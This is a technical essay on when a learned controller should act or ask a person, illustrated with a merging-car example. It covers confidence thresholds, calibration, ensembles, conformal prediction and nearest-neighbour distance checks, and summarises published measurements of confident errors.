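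Good calibration doesn't ensure that a confidence threshold will catch errors. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 decisions right and reports 0.9 confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold lets through all of its decisions or none. Another classifier reports 0.6 for its 90 right decisions and 0.55 for its 10 wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.58 blocks only the errors. Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, but a threshold can separate errors from right decisions only if the score ranks the errors lower.

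State B shows that confidence can be calibrated without separating wrong merges from safe ones. Suppose a log contains 1,000 merges into 15 m gaps, each with a reported confidence of 0.982. If 18 of them were in front of an approaching car and the other 982 were right, the confidence is perfectly calibrated on this log. But the 18 wrong merges have the same score as the 982 safe ones, and a higher score than a safe merge into a 13 m gap, which scores 0.92.

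Recalibration usually doesn't change such rankings. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number. Dividing the merging car's scores by 2 lowers the confidence in state B from 0.982 to 0.88, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the gate now asks. But keeping the old scores and raising the threshold to 0.988 would have produced the same gate. With three or more actions, temperature scaling can change the order of two states, but Rabanser and Papernot show that this requires an unusual coincidence among the scores of the losing actions.

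Rabanser and Papernot measure a gate against an ideal one that lets through every right decision before any wrong one. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, the ideal gate makes no errors until coverage exceeds 90%. At 95% coverage, its accuracy is 0.90 / 0.95 = 94.7%. A real gate with a selective risk of 5% at 80% coverage is five percentage points less accurate than the ideal one. They trace such shortfalls to five sources, which the merging example can illustrate.

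| Source of the shortfall | In the merging example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The record does not determine the right action | A hidden car enters the gap | Nothing, unless the record gains a feature |
| The classifier is too simple | The rule cannot learn a narrow exception for trailers | A more flexible classifier |
| The score ranks errors above right decisions | An approaching car at 15 m scores above a safe gap of 13 m | A score that uses more information |
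| The test set is small | Ten demonstrations decide the threshold | More labeled states |
| Training was imperfect, or conditions have changed | Drivers cut in more often on a new road | Better training, and checks for change |

Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources overlap, so an engineer can't always assign an error to one row. Their experiments still support the main distinction. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but barely changed the shortfall. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced it most. Blurring or otherwise corrupting the images increased the shortfall, as did testing a cancer detector on slides from another hospital.

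They also describe a useful test for whether the confidence score wastes information. An engineer trains a second model to predict whether each of the classifier's decisions is right. If this model finds errors better than the confidence score does, the score ranks errors badly and a better gate is possible. The second model needs labeled errors to learn from, so the test wouldn't reveal state B in a log that contains no approaching cars.

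### Confidence far from the demonstrations

For a large family of neural networks, confidence eventually rises as a state becomes less like the demonstrations. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

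A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the raw score of every action is a linear function of the input. The theorem assumes that no two actions have the same slopes in any region, which holds for practically any trained network. Under this assumption, for almost every input x, multiplying x by a large enough number brings the confidence in some action arbitrarily close to 1.

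The proof follows the input outward along a straight line:

1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never enter it again. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one for good.
2. In that last region every raw score changes at a constant rate. Except in rare directions where two actions tie, one action's score grows fastest, and its lead over the others increases without limit.
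3. As the lead grows, the softmax formula brings the leader's probability toward 1 and the others toward 0.

The merging car's rule is the simplest case, with a single region. Doubling both measurements in state B gives a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 12 m/s. The gap still closes in 2.5 seconds, and the state is further from every demonstration, but confidence in merging rises from 0.982 to 0.9999999.

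Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, which compute each raw score as a weighted sum over the training examples. An example's contribution shrinks with its distance from the input as exp(−γ × distance²), where the constant γ controls how quickly it shrinks. When the input is far from every example, all the contributions are close to zero, so the raw scores are nearly equal and each of K actions gets a probability close to 1/K.

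Their second theorem gives the distance at which this happens. To keep every probability within ε of 1/K, the squared distance to the nearest example must be at least

(1/γ) × log(α / log(1 + K × ε))

where α is the largest total difference between two actions' weights. With two actions, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.3, the distance is about 1.75. Beyond that, the confidence cannot exceed 0.8, and a gate at 0.9 always asks.

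The ReLU result applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness and real gaps and closing speeds are bounded, so the theorem does not show that a particular camera image or traffic scene will get a confidence near 1. In practice, though, a network that Hein and colleagues trained on handwritten digits classified some photographs of animals and vehicles as digits with up to 99.6% confidence. When they retrained it to assign equal probability to all ten digits on noise images, and on the nearby images where it was most confident, its average confidence on such photographs fell close to the 10% expected from guessing, though a few still reached about 40%.

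A network can also be confident near its training data. Chernova and Veloso note that examples arranged in a ring can make many classifiers most confident in the empty middle. The theorem doesn't apply to state C, which is not far from the demonstrations.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities. The models tend to agree when the demonstrations determine the answer, but they may disagree when the demonstrations don't, which lowers the average confidence.

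An ensemble can help when its members start with different values for a weight that training never changes, such as the merging car's weight on closing speed. Suppose five members start with weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In state B, their probabilities of merging are 0.12, 0.73, 0.982, 0.999 and 0.99995. The average is 0.77, so the car asks instead of merging. In a safe 15 m gap, the closing speed is 0, so all five give 0.982 and the car merges. No threshold on a single model's confidence could separate these two states.

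But designers usually start training from small weights. With starting weights of −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1, the five probabilities in state B range from 0.968 to 0.990 and average 0.980, so the car merges. All five members learned from the same demonstrations, so they all lack the same information, and small random differences in starting weights don't make them disagree enough to reveal that. In state C, even very different starting weights would not help, because the recorded closing speed is 0 and every member gives the answer it would give in a safe gap.

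Grimmett and colleagues found evidence for averaging in an older comparison of classifiers for detecting traffic lights, pedestrians and other objects on the road. Support vector machines and a boosted classifier each use a single rule, while Gaussian process classifiers average over many plausible rules. On traffic lights, the best classifiers of the two kinds were almost equally accurate, but the Gaussian process classifiers were much less confident in their mistakes. They were also less confident when right, so a robot using them would ask for help more often. A random forest, which averages over many decision trees, was rarely confident about anything.

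Querying one model repeatedly is a substitute that takes fewer resources, but it detects unstable answers and can miss an error that the model repeats. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected factual questions that language models had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.95, and asked each question ten more times with some randomness. In 68.4% of cases, the models kept giving the same wrong answer. Agreement among the repeated answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another, barely better than guessing.

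Reordering the options reveals more unstable answers than repeating the same question. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested the decision model Jev on multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. On 1,987 cybersecurity questions, 37.4% of the answers changed with the order, while only 9.2% changed over four identical calls. Averaging over the four orders raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.1%. An agent that chooses its next action from a list could use the same method.

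Reordering the options is less promising against confident errors. Jev favoured the first option when its top probability was below 0.5, but Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found no such preference above 0.9. They got nearly all of the improvement by reordering the options for only the 40% of questions on which Jev was least confident, and a gate would usually have sent those questions to a person anyway.

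### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single chosen action with a set of actions, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The system can act when the set holds one action and ask when it holds more. For the merging car and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 labeled states that played no part in training.
2. For each, compute 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the right action. A high value means that the classifier did badly.
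3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th from the bottom. Suppose it is 0.6.
4. In a new state, keep every action whose value is at most 0.6, which means every action with a probability of at least 0.4.

In state A the probabilities are 0.54 and 0.46, so the set contains both actions and the car asks. In state B the set contains only "merge", which has probability 0.982, so the car merges.

If the new state comes from the same source as the 99, the value for its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The value therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right action. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poorly calibrated or inaccurate.

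The guarantee requires new states to be like the 99 in the sample. If those all have a closing speed of 0, the guarantee does not extend to a road with approaching cars. Even when the new states match the sample, the guarantee is an average over all states. Suppose an approaching car is present in 5% of states, both in the sample and in use, and the set always leaves out the right action in those states. If the set contains the right action in 95% of the remaining states, it does so in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of all states, so the guarantee holds even though the car merges in front of every approaching car.

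The 90% figure covers all states together, so the error rate can exceed 10% on the decisions that the car makes alone. In a two-action problem, a set with both actions always contains the right one, so every failure comes from a smaller set. If 50 of 100 states produce a single action and all 10 permitted failures fall among them, the selective risk (the error rate on those 50 decisions) is 20%. A designer who wants to limit the error rate of autonomous actions needs a method that controls that rate directly.

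### Confident errors in recent measurements

*CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) describes a model trained to sort plant photographs into 120 health categories and compressed for use on phones. The model made 252 errors on 16,363 test images. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have missed 82 of these errors, and a threshold of 0.99 would have missed 18. None of the errors had a confidence above 0.999.

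Ahmed and Abbas set thresholds on separate validation images, aiming for four levels of coverage, and then applied those thresholds to the test images. The approximate counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Coverage on the test images | Images sent to a person | Errors stopped | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.9% | 340 | 157 | 95 |
| 94.8% | 850 | 201 | 51 |
| 89.9% | 1,650 | 205 | 47 |
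| 79.7% | 3,320 | 210 | 42 |

The first 340 referrals catch more than half of the errors, and the model was wrong on nearly half of those images. Lowering coverage from 94.8% to 79.7% sends about 2,470 more images to a person but catches only 9 more errors. That is one error in about 275 images, about the same rate as among the images the model keeps, so in this range its confidence barely distinguished errors from correct answers. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so results on an unfamiliar farm could be worse.

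The same threshold can also give different error rates on different tasks. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares measured Jev's error rate among answers with a top probability of at least 0.9. It was 3.9% of 848 answers on biology, 7.5% of 550 on cybersecurity, and 38.1% of 21 on the scientific literature, where the 95% interval ran from 21% to 59%. If one error is as bad as asking ten questions, then acting on a biology answer is on average 0.39 times as bad as asking, while acting on a literature answer is 3.8 times as bad.

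Across all ten question sets, Jev's expected calibration error was only 0.034 and its AUROC was 0.820. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares caution that these pooled figures overstate the model's performance, because its confidence partly reflects which set a question comes from. Within single sets, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 and calibration error reached 0.193. An operator should therefore measure the error rate above the threshold separately for each kind of decision.

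Language models can do far worse. Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the successive pieces of its answer. Mistral-7B gave 5,537 answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, but only 74.6% of them were right. Qwen-8B gave 6,965 such answers, and 73.8% were right. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.95 suits a task in which an error is 20 times as bad as asking a question. With about a quarter of these answers wrong, acting on them would be, on average, about five times as bad as asking a question each time.

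A stricter threshold helped little. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident fifth of these answers, accuracy rose to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and 79.3% for Qwen-8B, so more than a fifth of each model's remaining answers were still wrong.

Much of the overconfidence came from the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Before those stages, Mistral-7B answered 2,475 of 22,267 questions with a confidence of at least 0.95 and got 97 of those answers wrong (4%). Afterwards, it gave about 5,500 such answers and got 1,366 wrong (25%). Huang and colleagues attribute part of the change to a training objective that keeps rewarding a wider margin between the preferred answer and the rejected one, even when the model lacks the knowledge to choose between them. Capping that margin reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by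 up to 35% during prolonged training.

The models in this study are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and they answered factual questions instead of choosing actions. The results therefore don't predict a newer agent's error rate, but they show that further training can make an unchanged threshold unsafe. An operator who updates a model needs to measure its confident errors again.

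## Adding a nearest-neighbour distance check

A confidence threshold cannot separate the dangerous merge in state B from a safe merge into a 15 m gap, because both have a confidence of 0.982. Chernova and Veloso's Confident Execution algorithm adds a second check that can tell them apart. This check measures the distance from the current state to the closest demonstration, and the system asks for help if that distance is too large, however high the confidence.

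### The Confident Execution algorithm

The learner starts with no demonstrations. Its confidence threshold is infinite and its distance threshold is 0, so at first it asks about every state. At each time step, unless an earlier action is still in progress, it does the following:

1. Read the sensors to get the current state.
2. Find the closest demonstration and compute the distance d to it. This is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the features.
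3. Query the classifier, which returns an action, a confidence c and the decision boundary that produced this confidence.
4. Carry out the action if c is above that boundary's confidence threshold and d is below the distance threshold.
5. Otherwise, pause and ask the teacher. If an answer has arrived, add the state and the answer to the demonstrations, retrain the classifier, recompute both thresholds and carry out the teacher's action. If not, go back to step 1.

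The algorithm sets the distance threshold at three times the mean distance from a demonstration to the closest other demonstration. The mean adapts to the spacing of the data, so the same rule works in any task. Chernova and Veloso give no derivation for the factor of three.

Each answer adds a demonstration at the state where the learner was unsure, so that state has a distance of 0 the next time. Requests become rarer as demonstrations cover the common states. On the simulated highway, the learner began with 300 demonstrations from about a minute of driving and retrained after every ten new ones. Chernova and Veloso did not run the same learner without the distance check, so their collision rates don't show how much the check contributed.

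### A ring with nothing in the middle

They add a second check because the classifier's confidence can be high even far from every demonstration, such as in the empty centre of a ring of examples.

Suppose a teacher drives a robot around a pit and records 20 evenly spaced positions on a circle with a radius of 5 m, all labeled "forward". The highway learner modeled each action with bell-shaped Gaussian distributions. A single Gaussian fitted to these positions peaks at the centre, where its density is about 2.7 times as high as on the circle, so "forward" scores highest over the pit.

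The distance check narrowly stops the robot. The centre is 5 m from every demonstration, and neighbouring demonstrations are 1.56 m apart, so the threshold is 4.69 m. With 18 demonstrations on the same circle, the spacing would be 1.74 m and the threshold 5.21 m, so the robot would drive into the pit. Whatever the radius, the rule protects the centre of an evenly spaced ring only if the ring has at least 19 demonstrations.

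Real classifiers also stay confident as their inputs become less familiar. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens trained models to distinguish program functions with a security flaw from the repaired versions (*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, 2026). They sorted 1,690 test functions into ten equal groups by distance from the training data. The accuracy of one language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its mean confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

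### The two checks on the merging car

The car's 31 demonstrations are 0.5 m apart and all have a closing speed of 0. The mean nearest-neighbour distance is therefore 0.5 and the threshold is 1.5. (Adding metres to metres per second in this way is questionable, and the result depends on the choice of units.)

| State | Gap | Closing speed | Confidence in "merge" | Distance | What the car does | Right action |
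|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gap slightly short | 10.2 m | 0 m/s | 0.54 | 0.2 | Asks, because of confidence | Stay |
| B, car closing from behind | 15 m | 6 m/s | 0.982 | 6 | Asks, because of distance | Stay |
| C, unrecorded car entering | 15 m | 0 m/s | 0.982 | 0 | Merges | Stay |
| Long, clear gap | 25 m | 0 m/s | Above 0.9999 | 5 | Asks, because of distance | Merge |

The new check stops the merge in state B because it uses closing speed, which the fitted formula ignores. It does not catch the error in state C, because that state's record exactly matches a demonstration. Over states A to C, coverage falls from 67% to 33%. Selective risk is still 100%, but the car now makes one confident error instead of two.

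The last row of the table shows a false alarm. A clear 25 m gap is easier than anything the teacher demonstrated, but it is 5 m from the longest demonstrated gap, so the car asks. The car would also ask about a 15 m gap when the car behind is falling back at 3 m/s. Distance has no direction, so the check treats a change that makes merging safer the same as one that makes it more dangerous.

### How the data move the threshold

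Suppose the teacher adds one demonstration of staying in state B, with a gap of 15 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s. Its nearest neighbour is 6 away, so this single outlier raises the mean to (31 × 0.5 + 6) / 32 = 0.67 and the threshold to 2.0, which loosens the check for every input.

The looser threshold can let a dangerous merge through. Suppose training on the new demonstration stops after the single step worked out earlier, which gives closing speed a weight of −0.59. With a gap of 16.9 m and a closing speed of 5.5 m/s, the confidence in merging is 0.91 and the distance to the new demonstration is 1.96. The old threshold of 1.5 would have stopped the merge, but the new threshold of 2.0 allows it, even though the gap will close in about three seconds and the nearest demonstration is labeled "stay". Further training would lower the confidence here but would not change the distance threshold.

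A second demonstration beside the first, at 15 m and 5.5 m/s, would bring the mean back to 0.5. The threshold therefore depends on how the demonstrations are arranged, which can have perverse effects. If a designer keeps only every fifth of the original 31 to save memory, the spacing becomes 2.5 m and the threshold 7.5, so having less data leads the car to merge in state B. If the teacher records every original state twice, every nearest-neighbour distance is 0, so the threshold is 0 and the car never acts alone.

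The rule also gives little control over how often ordinary states fail the check. By Markov's inequality, at most a third of the demonstrations can be at least three times the mean distance from their nearest neighbour, but the actual share may be far smaller.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual way to set the threshold by percentile, which is to compute the nearest-neighbour distances within the reference data, sort them, and choose the value that a fixed share of them, such as 95%, do not exceed. For the 32 merging demonstrations, this is the 30th value, 0.5, and the outlier at 6 does not affect it. However, about 5% of ordinary states will fail the check if they resemble the reference data, which means about ten needless questions in 200 merging decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, the car also asks whenever the closing speed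 is above 0.5 m/s, even at gaps where such a speed is harmless.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system that instead measures how close the current state is to known errors, which are states in which a person judged that a robot had gone wrong. The system gives an alert when the current state is within a set radius of one of them. With 19 such states and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the radius is the 18th smallest of their nearest-neighbour distances. On average, the system will then give no alert in at most 10% of the runs that reach an error state. Like any conformal guarantee, this does not cover state B unless the recorded errors include approaching cars.

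### Dense and sparse regions

A single threshold for the whole data set works poorly when some situations have many demonstrations and others have few. Suppose the teacher adds eight demonstrations on a motorway, with gaps of 30 to 100 m in steps of 10 m and a closing speed of 0. The mean nearest-neighbour distance over all 39 demonstrations is then 2.45, which makes the threshold 7.3. This threshold is reasonable for long gaps, where the demonstrations are 10 m apart, but it also lets the car merge in state B.

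Dividing each distance by the spacing between nearby demonstrations separates the two cases. State B is 6 away from demonstrations that are 0.5 apart, so its ratio is 12. A clear gap of 65 m is 5 away from demonstrations that are 10 apart, so its ratio is 0.5. A threshold of 3 on this ratio stops the merge in state B and allows the one on the motorway.

The local spacing is estimated from several neighbours, and if their number is fixed, some may belong to a different group of examples. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual sounds, checks for this by dividing each neighbour's distance by the next one's and looking for a sharp drop in the ratio. If the four nearest examples are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 4.0 away, the ratios are 0.83, 0.86 and 0.18, so the fourth example probably belongs to another group and only the first three should count.

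Rare actions can cause a similar problem. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies a distance check to images of tissue. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an example is from the average of a class, relative to that class's spread. A single threshold that accepted 99% of all the distance scores worked for healthy tissue but rejected a significant fraction of known abnormalities. The paper therefore sets a separate threshold for each class and uses the one for the class the classifier predicts. In a car, this would help with actions the teacher seldom demonstrates, such as braking. However, if the classifier predicted the wrong action, the check would use the wrong threshold.

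### One neighbour or several

If the check uses only the nearest neighbour, a single stray demonstration makes the area around it count as familiar. If it uses the distance to the k-th nearest demonstration, an area counts as familiar only when several demonstrations are close by. After the teacher's one demonstration in state B, the nearest-neighbour distance there is 0, but the second-nearest demonstration is still 6 away.

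A larger k makes the edges of the data look less familiar. For k = 5, a demonstrated state at a gap of 15 m has a distance of 1, because it has examples on both sides. At 20 m, where all the examples are on one side, the distance is 2.

The best k varies greatly between data sets. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used k = 1,000 on ImageNet, which has about 1,000 training photographs in each of 1,000 classes. With only 1% of the photographs, the best k fell to 10. Ievtushenko and colleagues found that one neighbour worked best for program code. Their AUROC for separating unfamiliar functions from familiar ones fell from 0.739 at k = 1 to 0.598 at k = 100. Code contains many small groups of similar functions, so a hundred neighbours usually come from several groups. A designer therefore has to choose k on the system's own data,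 and again if the amount of data changes greatly.

### The cost of searching

Finding the nearest of 31 demonstrations takes no noticeable time, but a large system has to store every example and search them for each decision. Sun and colleagues stored 2,048 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, which takes more than 10 GB. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) calls this a practical limitation of the method, because a fixed-size summary cannot replace the stored examples and someone must maintain the index when they change. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also warns of significant memory and computing requirements.

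The search can add little delay. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image with all of ImageNet stored, compared with 7.0 for the classifier alone. With a random 1% of the images stored, the search added no measurable time and detection was about as good. But a random 1% of a robot's demonstrations would leave out most of the rare situations, and the robot would ask about them again.

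Approximate search is faster because it doesn't examine every example, but it may miss the true nearest neighbour. Any other example it finds is at least as far away, so a system with a fixed distance threshold may ask unnecessarily, but it will not act when an exact search would have made it ask.

### When closeness would guarantee a right action

A state that passes the distance check is close to a demonstration. For that to guarantee a right action, two further conditions must hold, assuming that the teacher's labels are right:

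1. The correct action does not change within the threshold distance of the demonstration.
2. The classifier chooses the action on that demonstration's label.

The second condition ensures that the chosen action is the one the teacher took in the demonstrated state, where it was correct. The first condition ensures that this action is also correct in the current state.

Confident Execution tests neither condition. It computes the distance to the nearest neighbour but discards that neighbour's label, so it cannot detect when the classifier's action differs from the label. In the 16.9 m gap described above, the car merged although its nearest demonstration was labelled "stay". Comparing the classifier's action with that label would have caught the disagreement, and the label is already in memory.

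The first condition is harder to test because it concerns states that nobody has demonstrated. Suppose a safe merge needs a gap of 10.5 m plus 3 m for every 1 m/s of closing speed. At a gap of 13.5 m and a closing speed of 1.4 m/s, the car needs 14.7 m and should stay. The nearest demonstration, at 13.5 m and 0 m/s, is 1.4 away and labeled "merge". The classifier also outputs "merge", with a confidence of 0.94, so both checks pass and the car merges when it should stay.

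With this safety rule, the shortest distance from a demonstrated gap g above 10.5 m to a state where the right action changes is (g − 10.5) / √10. This distance reaches 1.5 only when g is at least about 15.2 m, so of the demonstrations in which merging was right, only the ten from 15.5 to 20 m are far enough from the boundary for a threshold of 1.5. A rough estimate of the boundary can be enough to show that a threshold is far too wide, though a designer who knew the boundary this precisely would hardly need a learned classifier. The designer can also ask the teacher about states just inside the threshold distance and see whether the answers change.

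In state C, no threshold is small enough, because the unrecorded car changes the correct action at a distance of 0.

Pairs of nearly identical inputs with opposite answers also occur in practice. In Ievtushenko and colleagues' data, a flawed function and its repaired version often differ by only a few symbols, such as an added length check. Even for functions similar to the training data, their classifier judged both functions correctly in only 39.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

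### Known and unknown space in safe exploration

Robots that improve by trial and error use the same kind of boundary to limit damage. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state known if it lies within a set distance of a stored case. In a known state, the learner tries small random variations on the stored action. In an unknown state, it hands control to an existing controller that is safe but mediocre. The learner therefore doesn't have to wait for a teacher to decide what to do, which isn't possible for a helicopter in flight.

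García and Fernández explicitly assume that nearby states have similar optimal actions and that an optimal action never leads to damage. They also assume that the known space contains no states in which damage has occurred. Their threshold is the mean distance between consecutive states while the safe controller is running. It therefore depends on how often the system records its state, which is an arbitrary choice. Recording twice as often reduces the threshold by about half. They warn that a wrong threshold can cause the system to treat an unknown state as known, leading to damage or injury.

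Their helicopter task shows how errors accumulate when a system always copies the nearest example. They stored 600,000 cases from 100 flights by the safe controller. A learner that copied the action of the nearest case, however distant, kept crashing. Each copied action was slightly wrong for the new state, and these small errors took the helicopter far from any stored case, where the copied actions were badly wrong. Their algorithm therefore returns control to the safe controller once the distance to the nearest case exceeds the threshold.

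To keep searches fast, the method also caps the number of stored cases and deletes those used least often. These may include rare but important cases. The space around a deleted case becomes unknown again, so the safe controller takes over there.

### Distance as a detector of unusual inputs

Detecting unfamiliar states has become its own field, usually called out-of-distribution detection. Its standard task is to separate inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't. Most of its methods measure distances between a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final scores, rather than between raw pixels.

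Sun and colleagues made the nearest-neighbour version popular in 2022. They store the feature vector of every training image, scaled to length 1, and reject a new image if its k-th nearest neighbour is too far away. They set the distance threshold so that the check accepts 95% of ordinary images, then count how many unusual images it accepts. The table compares their method with a plain confidence threshold on the same ImageNet classifier.

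| Unusual images | Accepted by confidence | Accepted by distance |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| SUN (scenes) | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| Places (scenes) | 74.0% | 78.2% |
| Textures | 68.0% | 10.9% |
| Average | 67.0% | 54.7% |

The better average comes almost entirely from the textures, which look least like ImageNet's photographs of objects. On two of the other three sets, distance was worse than confidence. Sun and colleagues reduced the average to 38.5% by retraining the network to place images of the same class close together, so the method depends heavily on the network that supplies the features.

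They also proved that their rule can match the best possible one for separating ordinary inputs from unusual ones. If the k-th neighbour is close, many training examples must lie nearby, so ordinary inputs are common there. The theorem assumes that unusual inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the regions where ordinary ones are common. An unusual input that looks like an ordinary one breaks this assumption. The theorem also covers only whether an input is unusual, not whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

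In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) confirmed that distance methods are weak on inputs that resemble the training data. The methods easily catch images from a different domain but often miss new classes from a familiar one. They trace part of the problem to extreme training examples, which can be closer to unusual images than to ordinary ones. The demonstration that the merging car's teacher added in state B is one such example. The paper's method pulls extreme feature values back to a percentile of the training data before measuring distance. This lowered the nearest-neighbour method's rate of wrongly accepting iNaturalist images by a modest 5.65 percentage points.

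Researchers have not settled on the best distance either. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbour distance was faster and more accurate than Mahalanobis distance. Agia tried several measures of distance from the training observations as baselines for detecting robot failures, and found Mahalanobis distance the most stable. The result also depends heavily on the test. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.957 on photographs of house numbers, but only 0.483 on images with some of the same kinds of object as the familiar ones, such as vehicles and animals.

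The results on program code are the most relevant to designing a gate, because Ievtushenko and colleagues measured errors as well as unfamiliarity. Their smaller classifier correctly classified 83.4% of the functions in the nearest tenth and 47.9% in the farthest. Despite this large drop, distance predicted its errors with an AUROC of only 0.593. If a gate let the classifier act only on the nearest 30% of functions, the selective risk would be 28.4%, compared with 38.6% if it acted on all of them. This would reduce the error rate by about a quarter and coverage by 70%.

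The classifier correctly classified 57.4% of functions with flaws disclosed in a later year, which were the farthest from the training data on average. It correctly classified only 51.7% of functions from software projects left out of training, although these were closer.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better distance rules cannot fix this. A distance method tests whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but an input of a new kind may have features close to them. They trained a network on pictures of planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them nearly the same features.

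## Choosing the features in which distance is measured

State B is 6 away from the nearest demonstration because the car records closing speed in metres per second. If the car used tens of metres per second, the distance would be 0.6. The demonstrations would still be 0.5 apart and the threshold 1.5, so state B would pass the distance check and the car would merge, although nothing on the road had changed. If the car used kilometres per hour, the distance would be 21.6, and the car would ask whenever another car approached at more than 1.5 km/h, which is slower than walking pace.

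### Units and irrelevant measurements

The usual remedy for mismatched units is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. That fails here because closing speed never varied, so its standard deviation is 0. Even when the division is possible, it weights each feature by how much it varied, which may have little to do with how much the feature matters.

It is better to scale a feature by how much it affects the right action. Under the safety rule used earlier, a merge needs 3 m more gap for every 1 m/s of closing speed, so the designer can multiply closing speed by 3. State B is then 18 from the nearest demonstration. The state with a 13.5 m gap and a closing speed of 1.4 m/s, which wrongly passed both checks, moves from a distance of 1.4 to 4.2, so the car asks. The threshold of 1.5 also becomes safe around 15 demonstrations, up from ten. The right action now changes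 at a distance of (g − 10.5) / √2 from a demonstration with gap g, and this exceeds 1.5 for the demonstrations from 13 to 20 m. A rough estimate of the factor would give much of this benefit.

Irrelevant features cause a different problem by raising the distance threshold. Suppose the car also records 100 quantities irrelevant to merging, each varying at random with a standard deviation of 1. Each adds 2, on average, to the squared distance between two states, so two states with the same gap and closing speed are now typically about 14 (√200) apart. Each demonstration is now about 13 from its nearest neighbor, which raises the threshold to about 38. State B is about 14 from its nearest demonstration, so it passes easily.

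Dropping the irrelevant features would solve this, but the designer has to know which ones are irrelevant. Li and colleagues measured how much these features hurt detection in four networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the directions that best separated ordinary images from a particular set of unusual ones raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the directions chosen for one set of unusual images made detection worse on two other sets. A designer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar state to expect can't choose the right directions in advance.

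### Distances between raw images

A camera image has thousands of features, and most of their variation is irrelevant to the action. Suppose an image has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. An approaching car that covers 100 pixels and changes each by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 5. Slightly brighter sunlight that adds 0.1 to every pixel moves it 10. A distance check on the pixels would therefore treat the change in sunlight as twice as unfamiliar as the car.

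Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They replaced the goldfinch with a pineapple in one copy of a photograph and added random noise to another. Both copies are the same pixel distance, 19, from the original.

They also prove that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance always places an input closer to every input with the same right answer than to any input with a different one. Then, with one labeled example of each class, copying the label of the nearest example would classify every input correctly. A gate can work with a weaker distance, since the right action only has to stay the same within the threshold distance. But the proof explains why no general-purpose formula for distance will work, and why designers look for one fitted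 to the task.

### Distance in a network's internal features

The standard choice is to measure distance between a network's internal features. Training has made these sensitive to what matters for the task and insensitive to much of what doesn't, such as the sunlight. The weakness is that the network learns what matters only from the demonstrations.

In the merging car example, the classifier computes a single internal number, z = 0.8 × (gap − 10), and turns it into a probability. The value of z is 4 both in state B and in the safe demonstration with a 15 m gap, so the distance between them is 0 and the check passes state B at any threshold. The check misses the difference in closing speed because z doesn't depend on it.

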